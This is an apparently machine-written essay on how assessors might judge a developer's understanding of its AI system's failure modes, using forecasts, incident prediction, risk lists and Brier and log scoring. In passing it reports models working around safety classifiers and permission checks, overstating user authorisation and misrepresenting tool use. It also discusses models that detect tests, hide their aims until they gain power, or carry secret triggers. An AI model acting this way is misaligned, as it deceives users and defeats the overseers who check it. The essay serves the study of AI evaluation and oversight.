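# Cheap proxies for how well a developer understands its own AI system

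## Evaluations, failure modes and the idea of a cheap proxy

Companies that build large AI models test them before release, but the models still go wrong afterwards in ways the tests did not show. A company can therefore have many test results and still have a poor idea of how its own system will fail. Regulators, customers and insurers would like to know which companies have the better idea, but nobody can measure this directly. They can check whether staff correctly predicted test results before seeing them, whether staff foresaw the last accident, and whether the list of dangers staff wrote before release included what later happened. Each of these ought to go with a good understanding of the system, so it can serve as a proxy, something easy to observe that stands in for something hard to observe.

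### What a developer does before and after release

A large language model begins as a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The developer trains the network on a vast amount of text, then trains it further to behave as an assistant. Engineers don't write the model's behaviour line by line. As *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) puts it, "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown", so the developer has to test the model to find out how it behaves.

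An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, and developers run most of them before release. Some measure a capability, such as finding flaws in software, and others measure a tendency, such as how often the model goes along with a harmful request. In red-teaming, people or other AI models try to make the model misbehave. To evaluate GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, OpenAI used difficult requests from real traffic, human red-teaming, and a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent.

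The results go into a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards) runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas, including hacking, honesty under pressure and the model's own welfare. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and used outside testers for some. It also periodically publishes a risk report covering all its models, and in each card it explains how the new model changes the latest report's assessment. The 5.1 card came out on 1 September 2026, and by 11 November Mowshowitz (2026) was already reviewing its successor in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

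The developer monitors what the model does once people inside or outside the company are using it. An incident is an event, after release or in internal use, in which the system caused or nearly caused harm, or acted outside its permitted scope. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Several jurisdictions now have rules for reporting incidents, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, consider them too recent to know how useful they are.

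A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system can go wrong, such as working around a broken permission check. An incident is a single occasion when this happens, such as a model working around the check on somebody's files. The distinction matters for counting because one failure mode can produce a thousand incidents or none.

### Why test results are not enough

More testing helps, but OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes three limits. Test writers have to think of a harm before they can test for it. They also tend to pick prompts that have caused trouble before, so the failure rate on those prompts is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. Models can often tell when they are being tested, which may change how they behave. GPT-5.2 classed conversations from traditional evaluations as tests almost every time, compared with 5.4%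 of the time for real traffic.

Bengio and colleagues give examples of failures that evaluations can miss. Researchers got past a model's safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense. Language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so a developer that looked only at the benchmark would have missed the problem.

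A score measures how a model did on the test questions, but it doesn't show whether the team knows what the model will do on other questions.

### What it means to understand how a system fails

A team understands its system's failure modes to the extent that it can predict what will go wrong and how often, explain why, and say what change would prevent it. Having one of these abilities usually helps with the others, but a team can have one without the rest. For example, an engineer who has read last year's logs may predict next month's failure rate very well without any idea of the cause.

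Philosophers of the subject already use a similar division. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* compares the study of networks to a physicist's study of the weather, in which a good explanation lets the physicist predict the system and perhaps steer it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) emphasizes explanation more. On its account, researchers reach explanatory understanding by intervening on the parts of a system and finding the mechanism, and observing which outputs follow which inputs is not enough.

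An episode at OpenAI shows that these abilities don't always occur together. Some of the company's models used their web browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search, which staff named calculator hacking. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times in every 100,000 turns of conversation. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The forecast was bad, but the researchers could say that most of the error seemed to come from differences between their simulated environment and the real one. That is useful to know about a forecasting method, but it doesn't explain why the model cheats or how to stop it.

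Understanding in this sense is separate from how capable the system is and from how safe it is. A team may know which requests make its system behave dangerously and how often, and restrict access for that reason, while another team may release a harmless system by luck. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that its automated audit found less misaligned behaviour than in the earlier Mythos 5, though slightly more than in Opus 5, another recent model. Yet Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to its own increased uncertainty, after incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

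In an invented example, two teams, Alder and Birch, have trained the same model, a coding assistant, and run the same 200 safety tests on it. The model fails 8 of them, so both teams publish a score of 96%. Before the tests, Alder wrote that it expected 6 to 10 failures, nearly all where the user's instruction conflicts with a note in a file. Alder also wrote that the training examples had rewarded obeying whichever instruction came last, and that adding examples of such conflicts should remove most of the failures. Birch expected at most one failure and gave no reason. After release, the assistant deletes a file it should have left alone in 30 of every 100,000 sessions. Alder had forecast 20 and Birch 1.

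The two systems are identical, so they are equally capable and equally safe. A reader would find no difference between their system cards, only between the notes. Alder's one good forecast could be luck, and its theory about the training examples might be wrong even though its numbers were nearly right. An assessor would want to see a series of forecasts and whether the proposed fix worked. But Alder at least has a theory to start from when complaints about deleted files come in.

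### Why nobody can simply prove it

The direct way to establish that a team understands its model would be to show how the model's parameters produce its behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability research aims to do this but cannot yet do it for networks as large as the ones companies sell.

The clearest measure of the distance comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies deliberately tiny networks. In ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, a typical network has to find the position of the second-largest number in a short sequence. ARC counts an explanation as good if it lets a researcher work out the network's accuracy from its parameters, without running it on thousands of examples. For a network with 10 parameters, the researchers used the parameters' signs and relative sizes to derive an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured one. The largest network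 they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, while commercial models have billions or trillions. The next network they worked on seriously has 432 parameters. They roughly worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons compute and made little progress on most of the other 11. Checking every case by hand doesn't scale, because the number of cases grows exponentially with the network's depth.

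ARC's standard is strict, and some researchers think a looser kind of understanding is much closer to being achieved. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that people can now understand most single neurons even in very large models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. This is real progress on understanding individual neurons, but following all the neurons that matter at one moment is a separate task, which grows with the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token (a word or piece of a word) to keep its predictions almost unchanged. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family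 needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

Researchers can get partial answers about particular behaviours. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool that turns a model's internal state into readable text. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool identified cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. Such findings bear directly on explanation, but they cover one failure mode at a time and require specialists with access to the model's internals. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in this direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift away from a long-term agenda of fully understanding models and towards work that could be useful sooner, such as finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

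Assessors have no certificate of understanding to rely on. Mature safety-critical industries often require a system to meet a numerical reliability threshold. Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists cannot yet give similarly robust assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

### Three cheap proxies, and what would make them good

"Cheap" here means hours or days of work on records the team already keeps, such as evaluation results, planning documents, incident logs and old system cards. If a record is missing, creating it sometimes takes only minutes. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting evaluations, includes a step in which the developer registers the performance it expects, relative to a baseline, before running the test. Alan Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, points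 out that teams already running evaluations could try predicting the results at the same time, as a low-stakes experiment.

Three proxies do most of the work:

- **Forecast accuracy** is how close the team's stated expectations came to the results, both for evaluations and for the rate of misbehaviour after release.
- **Incident prediction** is whether the team had given sensible odds, for a stated period, to the kinds of incident that then occurred.
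- **Quality of the risk list** is how well the failure modes that the team wrote down before release match what later went wrong, and how specific the entries were.

Any of these proxies could turn out to be useless, for three possible reasons. The first is that teams may all score alike, and then an assessor couldn't use the proxy to decide which of them to trust. Chan raises this doubt about forecasts, since people in general may predict evaluation results badly, and every developer would then get a poor mark. That would be worth finding out once, but there would be little point in marking each developer again. Forecasts would be no more help if every developer got them right.

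A proxy must also track the hidden quality, and developers' own tests can fail to do this. One of Anthropic's evaluations asks a model to design DNA fragments that evade screening at companies that synthesise DNA. The automatic grader can pass a design that would yield no working virus and reject one that might work. Anthropic writes that it is increasingly concerned that the results are "not meaningful proxies" for whether the designs are biologically viable, and it intends to drop the test. Forecast accuracy raises a similar worry, because a team may predict a model's behaviour without understanding it. Researchers disagree about how serious that is.

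Finally, the proxy must be hard to fake. A developer that secretly runs the tests first and submits the results as its forecast will score well. A risk list that names every conceivable harm will match any incident, and a company that does little to look for incidents will have few to explain. Even honest teams respond to how they are scored. Chan notes that a regulator would have reason to punish underestimates of a model's capabilities more than overestimates, and that developers might then overestimate everything. To counter this, Chan suggests judging the reasoning that a team gives along with its numbers.

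Making a proxy harder to fake tends to make it more work to run. In Chan's sketch of a version for regulators, the developer's staff make their predictions in a controlled, monitored setting where they cannot run the test on the model, and the regulator builds new tests. This takes much more work than spending a few days with existing files. The version that uses existing files is safest where the team has little to gain by cheating, such as when it wants to find out how well it knows its model, or where the records carry dates that an outsider can check.

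## Whether predicting a model's behaviour shows understanding of it

A team that honestly and accurately forecasts its model's test results may just have copied the results of last year's model, or the results may have been easy to guess. An assessor therefore has to decide what a good score would show before collecting any forecasts. Safety researchers argued about this in 2023, mostly about rare and dangerous behaviour that testers can't provoke on demand.

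### Testing the developer as well as the model

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2023 that evaluations should look at the developer as well as the model. He largely accepted tests of capability, because a model trained specifically to do a task will have trouble hiding that it can. He worried about alignment, meaning whether a model really has the aims its developers wanted. A model with different aims could pass every test by behaving well while people were watching. Testers would have to outwit a capable opponent to catch it, and Hubinger thought it might be easier to avoid training such a model. His follow-up, *When can we trust model evaluations?*, keeps this distinction between capability and alignment.

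Under Hubinger's proposal, the developer would have to show that it understands what sort of model it has and why training produced that model. He said the test should accept any method of gaining this understanding, because methods change and companies would resist having one forced on them. It should require enough understanding to catch dangerous failure modes, and more as models become more capable. In a later comment he added that it should cover the worst case, not just average behaviour on a narrow set of inputs.

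Hubinger didn't know how to build this test, and he wasn't sure anyone yet understood a model well enough to pass it. Existing techniques fell short. Causal scrubbing, for example, checks an explanation of a network by scrambling the parts of the computation that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The explanation passes if the output stays much the same. But an explanation that treats the whole network as relevant also passes, because it leaves nothing to scramble.

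Another proposed measure of a developer's understanding is how well it can predict its model's behaviour in new situations. A developer that could do this reliably would know whether the model would turn on it given the chance. Hubinger objects that skill at predicting behaviour on ordinary tasks may not carry over to that question, and nobody can check directly whether it does. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it sees the factors of a particular enormous number. A tester who can't factor the number can't write the prompt that triggers the misbehaviour, and a forecaster with a perfect record on other prompts may not know what the model would do on this one. The example is artificial, but a model that waited for real power over its developers would raise the same problem, because a tester can't safely give it that power to see what happens.

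### Turner's test and the copying objection

Alex Turner, another safety researcher, proposed a much stricter prediction test the same year. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In Turner's test, a government would supply a few hundred varied prompts, such as "In the year 2042, humans finally", and the developer's staff would have to predict these probabilities without running the model. They could use other AI systems only if they could predict those systems equally well. A developer whose average error across the prompts exceeded a set limit could not release the model.

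Turner thought that staff who could do this would probably have to understand the model, and that companies would start to prefer models they could predict. But the test is hard. He expected that passing it for even a two-layer model with 6.3 million parameters would take serious effort and a research advance, and he wasn't sure that a deep general understanding would be enough. He thought a relaxed version, such as predicting which algorithm the model will write for a coding task, would be far too easy.

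Hubinger replied beneath the post that someone could predict a model without understanding it. A forecaster could get very good at the statistics of web text, since language models learn to imitate it. Or, if the rules allowed it, a developer could train a similar model and submit its answers as predictions. Turner pointed out that his rule on helper systems forbids copying from a model the staff can't predict. He granted that the rule needed work, because people can understand two components and still not understand what they do together. He thought the statistics of web text would help a forecaster only to a limited extent.

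Hubinger then raised a harder case, a highly capable model with hidden aims that imitates web text for as long as that serves those aims. Anyone who builds a good imitator of web text can predict this model very accurately until it detects a good chance to act on its aims. Turner still suspected that exact probabilities reveal something about a model's internals, but he conceded that passing the test shouldn't be enough to clear a model for release, and in June 2023 he dropped his claim that it was. In March 2024 he withdrew his endorsement of the whole proposal for a different reason. He had stopped believing in deceptive alignment, the scenario in which a model hides its aims.

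Other readers found ways to cheat. A developer could train the model to be very stupid, and so easy to predict, unless the prompt began with a secret string that the government didn't have. The commenter who suggested this compared it to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. A developer could also train the model towards simple word-pair statistics, just far enough for a table of word pairs to predict the model well enough to pass.

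Copying a previous model's results is probably a bigger problem for an assessor than cheating, because sensible teams copy anyway. In the invented example of Alder and Birch, Birch could have run the same 200 safety tests on its previous model, seen 8 failures and forecast 8 for the new one. Birch would then have matched Alder's forecast without any theory of why the failures happen.

ARC has not managed to explain one of its tiny networks, which has 432 parameters and gets 95.3% of its sequences right. Anyone who knows that figure can forecast about 953 correct answers in the next 1,000, and the forecast will be within 13 about nineteen times in twenty. Yet ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the accuracy as efficiently from the network's structure as by running examples. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains that running examples lets a researcher infer that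 there is some reason for the result without learning anything about that reason.

### What a pass and a failure are worth

Chan claims less for prediction than Turner did. If a developer's yes-or-no predictions are right only about half the time, Chan takes this as evidence that the developer has a poor understanding of how the model's behaviour generalises from one set of tests to other situations. A high score counts in the developer's favour, but it isn't proof of understanding. An assessor may learn a lot from a failure and very little from a success, depending on how hard the test is.

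Suppose that 50 of 100 developers understand their models. The prediction test is fairly easy, so 90% of those 50 pass it, and so do 60% of the rest, by copying from an earlier model. Of the 75 developers who pass (45 + 30), 45 understand their models, so a pass raises the assessor's estimate that a developer understands its model from 50% to 60%. Only 5 of the 25 who fail understand theirs, so a failure lowers the estimate from 50% to 20%.

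If the test is instead very hard, more like Turner's, perhaps only 40% of the developers who understand their system pass, along with 2% of those who don't. That gives 20 + 1 = 21 passes, 95% of them by developers who understand. Of the 79 developers who fail, 30 (38%) understand, so a pass is now more informative than a fail.

If a developer that understands its model passes a test with probability *a*, and one that doesn't passes with probability *b*, then by Bayes' rule a pass multiplies the odds of understanding by *a*/*b*, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*). If *a* is larger than *b*, a failure shifts the odds by a bigger factor than a pass exactly when *a* + *b* is greater than 1. So if half the developers understand their models, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass on any test that most developers pass, and weaker evidence on any test that most of them fail.

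Nobody knows *a* or *b* for real developers, and both depend on the rules. Restricting what staff may look at makes copying harder, which lowers *b*, but it can lower *a* as well. Chan warns against limits so strict that nobody could predict even a well-understood model. Small details of the test's setup can also change the results a lot, so staff may fail because they misjudged the setup, which is little evidence of how well they understand the model. For *b*, Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group of people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size. If the control group predicts as well as the developer does, the developer's score is not evidence of special knowledge.

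Repeating the test adds less evidence than independent tests would, because a copying method that works once will probably work again. If the same developers pass every time, four passes in a row on the easy test raise the assessor's confidence from 50% to only 60%, the same as one pass. If each pass were independent evidence, four passes would multiply the odds by 1.5 four times, raising the assessor's confidence to about 84%.

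ARC had a version of this problem in its own work, because an "explanation" of a network could pass by just stating the answer. It therefore required good estimates across many randomly drawn questions. An assessor could similarly ask about things that changed since the last model, where the developer has less to copy.

### Why a forecast counts for more than an explanation fitted afterwards

After an incident, almost any team can produce an explanation. Philosophers of science call it accommodation when someone builds a theory to fit known facts, and prediction when a theory fits facts that nobody used to build it. They have long disagreed about whether prediction is stronger evidence for a theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell held in the nineteenth century that a theory couldn't predict a surprising result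 by chance, and John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar".

*Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) uses probability theory and a thought experiment about coins to make the case for prediction. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another names all 100 outcomes beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person more about the last toss. The first person needed no method to recite known results. The second would get 99 tosses right by luck only once in 2⁹⁹ tries, so it is far more likely that this person has a reliable method.

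Suppose an assessor thinks that 1% of teams have a reliable way to forecast ten yes-or-no test results and that the rest guess at random. If a team gets all ten right, the assessor's confidence that it can forecast reliably should rise from 1% to about 91%, because a guesser would succeed once in 1,024 attempts on average. If the team instead explains all ten results afterwards, and any team could have done so, that confidence should stay at 1%.

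But this argument shows only that the method is reliable. Copying a similar model's result is also reliable, so Hubinger's objection still applies. Ptolemy's astronomy had an impressive record of novel predictions even though it wrongly put the earth at the centre of the universe. The advantage of predicting the result in advance also disappears when the pattern is obvious. In the philosopher Marc Lange's version of the coin story, the 99 tosses alternate between heads and tails, which leaves little reason to prefer either person's guess about the next toss. Likewise, a team deserves little credit for forecasting a 4% failure rate if the last five models all failed 4% of the time.

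Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the weakness of accommodation to overfitting. Data contain noise, and a theory with enough adjustable parts can fit the noise as well as the pattern. In their example, Annie builds her theory from all the data, while Penny builds hers from part of the data and predicts the rest. Someone who can't inspect the theories has a reason to prefer Penny's, because her success suggests that she didn't overfit the part she used. Someone who can inspect and score both theories doesn't need to know who predicted what. One such score is the Akaike criterion:

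score = log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the theory) − *k*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose one account of last year's incidents has two parameters and a log probability of −20, so it scores −20 − 2 = −22. A rival account has nine parameters and a log probability of −16, so it scores −16 − 9 = −25. The rival fits last year's incidents better, but its score is lower, so it will probably predict next year's incidents less accurately.

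A good post-mortem can therefore be strong evidence. The philosopher Deborah Mayo asks whether an explanation would probably have failed the test if it were false. Her example is a class's average exam score, which is sure to fit the students' scores because it is calculated from them, and is still correct. If the logs record the command that deleted a user's files, an engineer who identifies that command after the incident has strong evidence for the explanation. An engineer who searches fifty features of the training data for correlations with deletions has much weaker evidence, because at the usual 5% threshold two or three can be expected to correlate by chance.

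Hubinger suggested that if AI progress were slow enough, regulators could require developers to explain exactly why every past failure occurred. He considered this a pretty high bar, but it seems high only if the explanations could have turned out wrong. One way to find out whether they could is to ask what else they predict. For instance, Hubinger thought that a team that could fix a failure purely by removing training data would have shown something meaningful about its understanding, though retraining a large model to try this would be very expensive.

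John Maynard Keynes thought that the timing of a prediction has no value in itself. People who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that reason, rather than the timing, supports the theory. A correct prediction made without such a reason is only a lucky guess. This is a good argument for asking a team to write down its reasons along with its numbers. But outsiders often can't see or judge those reasons, and in that case a forecast dated before the results is useful indirect evidence that the team had some.

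The date of a prediction has to be genuine. *State of the field*, a survey of the philosophical debate, quotes the view that a scientist who pretended to have predicted results she already had would be doing something akin to fabricating data. Honest staff can also unknowingly tailor a theory to results they have seen. A frozen forecast guards against both, because its author records it before seeing the outcome and nobody can change it afterwards.

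Forecasting first does create a danger of its own. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that people who have committed themselves to a prediction have a motive to bend the data towards it, which people who haven't yet settled on a theory lack. Chan notes the same risk where developers run the tests whose results they have forecast. Dellsén measures the damage with Jeffrey's rule, a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain data:

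P(H) = P(H | D) × P(D) + P(H | not D) × P(not D)

Suppose an assessor would be 80% sure that the team understands its model if the reported results are accurate, and 30% sure if they aren't. An assessor who is 95% sure the results are accurate would then be 77.5% sure that the team understands its model, and one who is 75% sure would be 67.5% sure. Having somebody outside the team run the tests would recover much of the difference.

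### Average cases and worst cases

A team has average-case understanding if it can say how its model behaves over an ordinary run of inputs, and worst-case understanding if it can say what the model would do on the worst input it might meet, including inputs nobody has tried. A team can be good at one and very bad at the other. In Turner's test, for example, suppose that staff get 299 probabilities wrong by a factor of 1.1 and one wrong by a factor of 1,000. The one large error raises the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, only from a factor of 1.10 to about 1.13, so a developer could pass the test despite being completely wrong about the prompt that mattered most.

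Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, explains that a failure too unlikely to turn up in random samples can become much more likely when conditions change, and gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A team predicting that model's behaviour from 2026 traffic could be right every month until 2032. Chan mentions that a developer unsure of its results could run a wider range of evaluations instead of making predictions. This would help with many failures, but not with one whose trigger the testers can't think of or can't reproduce.

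Knowledge of a model's internals could in principle fill this gap. In a simplified example from ARC, a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. All three coincide once in 10¹⁸ cases, too rarely for testers to see. A researcher who knew about the conditions could measure each one separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results. ARC wants to estimate the rate of such failures without observing any. This work is still early. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* gives estimates that outperform sampling without running the model, but for simple, untrained networks.

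Forecast accuracy mostly measures average-case understanding, and only for situations like those in the tests or in past traffic. An assessor can use hostile test questions to measure some worst-case understanding, but can't score a forecast about an input that nobody can construct. The earlier arithmetic shows that passing an ordinary test is weak evidence of worst-case understanding. Suppose that 90% of developers with worst-case understanding pass, and that 85% of those without it also pass because they know how the model usually behaves. If half of all developers have worst-case understanding, a pass raises the probability that a developer has it from 50% to about 51%.

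Predicting incidents covers a somewhat wider range of conditions, because real users, some of them hostile, put a model into situations that its testers never thought of. A team that foresees the resulting incidents therefore knows something about how the model behaves in those situations too. But an assessor can score the team only on incidents that have happened, so the score doesn't cover misbehaviour that a model is withholding until it has an opportunity.

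The risk list is a team's most direct way to show that it has thought about worst cases, because the list can include failures that have never occurred. These entries are the hardest to grade, because if the failure doesn't happen, the assessor can't tell whether the team imagined a danger or saw a real one early. The assessor can still ask what in the model or its training led the team to write the entry, and then look for a test that could prove that reason wrong.

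## Setting and scoring a prediction test

Chan's prediction test has six steps. The administrator chooses an initial set of evaluations, whose results the team may see, and a test set, whose results the team must forecast. The administrator then stops the team from running the test set, describes the tests to the team and collects its forecasts. Finally, somebody runs the tests and a judge grades the forecasts. Chan's example is a regulator that licenses risky models, but a developer can use the same steps to test its own staff.

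### Choosing the evaluations

The administrator has to decide how different the test set should be from the initial set. Chan suggests that the test set could use the same kind of task with more varied inputs. It could also give the model extra tools, such as web search, since users will do that after release, or change how the model's surroundings respond to its actions. Finally, it could use different tasks. For example, if the initial evaluations included requests for help with some chemical weapons, the test set could include requests about others.

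A good score is weak evidence of understanding if the test questions closely resemble the initial tests, because the team can copy the initial results. If the questions have almost nothing in common with those tests, even a team that understands its model may do badly. An assessor who doesn't know how similar to make the questions can vary their similarity. Suppose a coding assistant's initial tests all use Python. Some test questions could cover new Python tasks, others could cover tasks in other programming languages, and others could cover file management. If the team forecasts well only on the Python tasks, the assessor has learned roughly where the team's understanding stops.

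Chan leaves open whether the tests should be realistic. Understanding how a model behaves in one use may not carry over to another, which is a reason to test the dangerous uses directly. However, simple, artificial tests can give a clearer view of how training generalises. Chan cites an experiment in which language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" tended not to learn "B is A". A team that had forecast this result would probably have a good theory of training, but the forecast wouldn't show much about whether a particular model is safe to release.

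Yes/no questions also need sensible thresholds. If the last model failed 8 of 200 safety tests, asking whether the new one will fail more than 100 is pointless. Asking whether it will fail more than 8 is better, but the answer may depend partly on luck. In the earlier example, Alder expected 6 to 10 failures. Even a team that knew the true failure rate was 4% would see a result in that range only about 63% of the time, so one miss of this kind is weak evidence that a developer doesn't understand its system.

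### Deciding what the team may see and do

A regulator can build new tests after the developer submits its model, so that the developer's staff have had no chance to run them. For an internal trial, a frozen forecast is usually enough. A simple way to freeze one is to compute a hash of the forecast file, a short string that changes if anybody edits the file, and send the string to someone outside the team before the tests run.

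Staff who can't run the test set may still write and run imitations of it. Chan suggests limiting the team's interaction with the model, its time, and its computing power. Strict limits measure what the team already knows, while looser limits also measure how quickly it can find things out, which matters too. An assessor could collect one forecast after an hour without the model and another after two days with it, and see how much more accurate the second is. The computing budget should at least be too small to train a similar model and copy its answers. Chan raises the possibility of asking for separate predictions at different budgets. An internal trial is a good place to try this because little depends on the result.

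The administrator must also decide how many results to reveal. A competition at NeurIPS 2026, a machine learning conference, asks entrants to predict whether an AI system will answer each question of an unseen benchmark correctly. It scores their predictions after they have seen 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 of the system's graded answers. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, simulated this using a predictor with three starting estimates of the system's accuracy, one of them correct. After about seven answers, the starting estimate made almost no difference. An assessor who wants to know what a team understood beforehand should therefore ask for forecasts before revealing more than a few answers from the same evaluation.

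Chan's last choice about information is how fully to describe the tests. A vague description makes the tests harder to imitate, but staff may misunderstand what they are forecasting. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, tried to balance these two concerns. They used a language model to describe the tests behind 2,290 published results, including the task, the source of the data, the scoring method and anything that might make the test hard. The descriptions left out the dataset's name and all numerical results. In a check of 60 descriptions, none revealed the score and one revealed the dataset's identity. The checkers rated the descriptions lower for preserving detail, at 3.94 out of 5, so some information useful to a forecaster was probably lost.

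The description should at least cover the technical setup. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, warn that different testing software can shift a score on the same benchmark by more than 5 points, and that random variation between runs can shift it by 1 to 3 points.

### Collecting the forecasts and running the tests

In Chan's example, the developer answers yes or no to each question. Probabilities are better, because a yes at 55% is a very different forecast from a yes at 95%. The team should also write a sentence or two of reasoning for each answer, which takes little time and is useful later.

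Asking the model each question several times reduces the noise in the result. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculates that when question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question instead of one reduce the variance of the score by a third, and four reduce it by half. Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. This changes the model's behaviour, so the team would be graded on a different model from the one it had forecast.

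### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The most common way to grade probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *y*)²

Here *N* is the number of questions, *p* is the forecast probability of yes, and *y* is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Some versions, including the one in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), add the squared errors for yes and for no, which doubles the score, so it's worth checking which version a developer has used.

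Suppose Cedar, another invented team, forecasts five results, and a group of outsiders who know only basic facts about the model forecast 60% for each.

| Cedar's forecast | Outcome | Cedar's squared error | Outsiders' squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | yes | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | no | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | no | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | yes | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| **Average** | | **0.254** | **0.240** |

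Cedar did better than the outsiders on three of the five questions but scored worse overall, because it was confident about the two it got wrong. It also scored slightly worse than somebody who said 50% every time.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a team can't expect to do better by stating anything other than what it believes. To see why, suppose a team thinks the chance of yes is *q* and states *p*. Its expected score is

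*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The team can't change *q*(1 − *q*), and (*p* − *q*)² is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the team does best by reporting what it believes. A team that believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if it says 70%, 0.25 if it says 90% and 0.30 if it says 100%. Many rules that look reasonable don't reward honest reports in this way. If the judge averaged the plain differences instead of their squares, the same team would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so it would do best by pretending to be certain.

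A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if the team wants the best score on average. If the team's licence depends on a pass mark it expects to miss, it may do better by gambling on extreme forecasts. This is a reason for a regulator to treat the score as one piece of evidence rather than set a single cutoff.

The logarithmic score, the average of −ln(probability given to what happened), is also proper, and lower is again better. Cedar scores 0.700, the outsiders 0.673 and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.693, the same order as before. The two rules differ more on rare events. Suppose one team gives a dangerous behaviour a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and the behaviour occurs. Their squared errors are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. *Scoring Rules*, a chapter of an online text on forecasting, points out that this sensitivity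 to small probabilities could be good or bad, depending on what the judge wants to reward.

Under the logarithmic score, a team that gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, whatever else it got right. According to Decision Science News, Robert Winkler avoided this in 1971 by treating any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. An assessor who does the same can't distinguish a forecast of one in a thousand from one in a million, so the floor should be lower for rare failures. For most questions about evaluation results, the Brier score is simpler and good enough.

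### Calibration and skill

A team is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. To check this, the judge groups similar forecasts and counts how often the answer was yes in each group. The groups need to be fairly large. If a perfectly calibrated team gives ten questions a 70% chance each, the number of yes answers will be anywhere from five to nine about 92% of the time.

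A team can be calibrated without knowing much. Suppose that half of 100 questions turn out yes. A team that said 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. A better team says 80% for 50 of the questions, of which 40 turn out yes, and 20% for the rest, of which 10 do. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.16. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal as making forecasts as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while keeping them calibrated. The Brier score covers both, because it splits into three parts:

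Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

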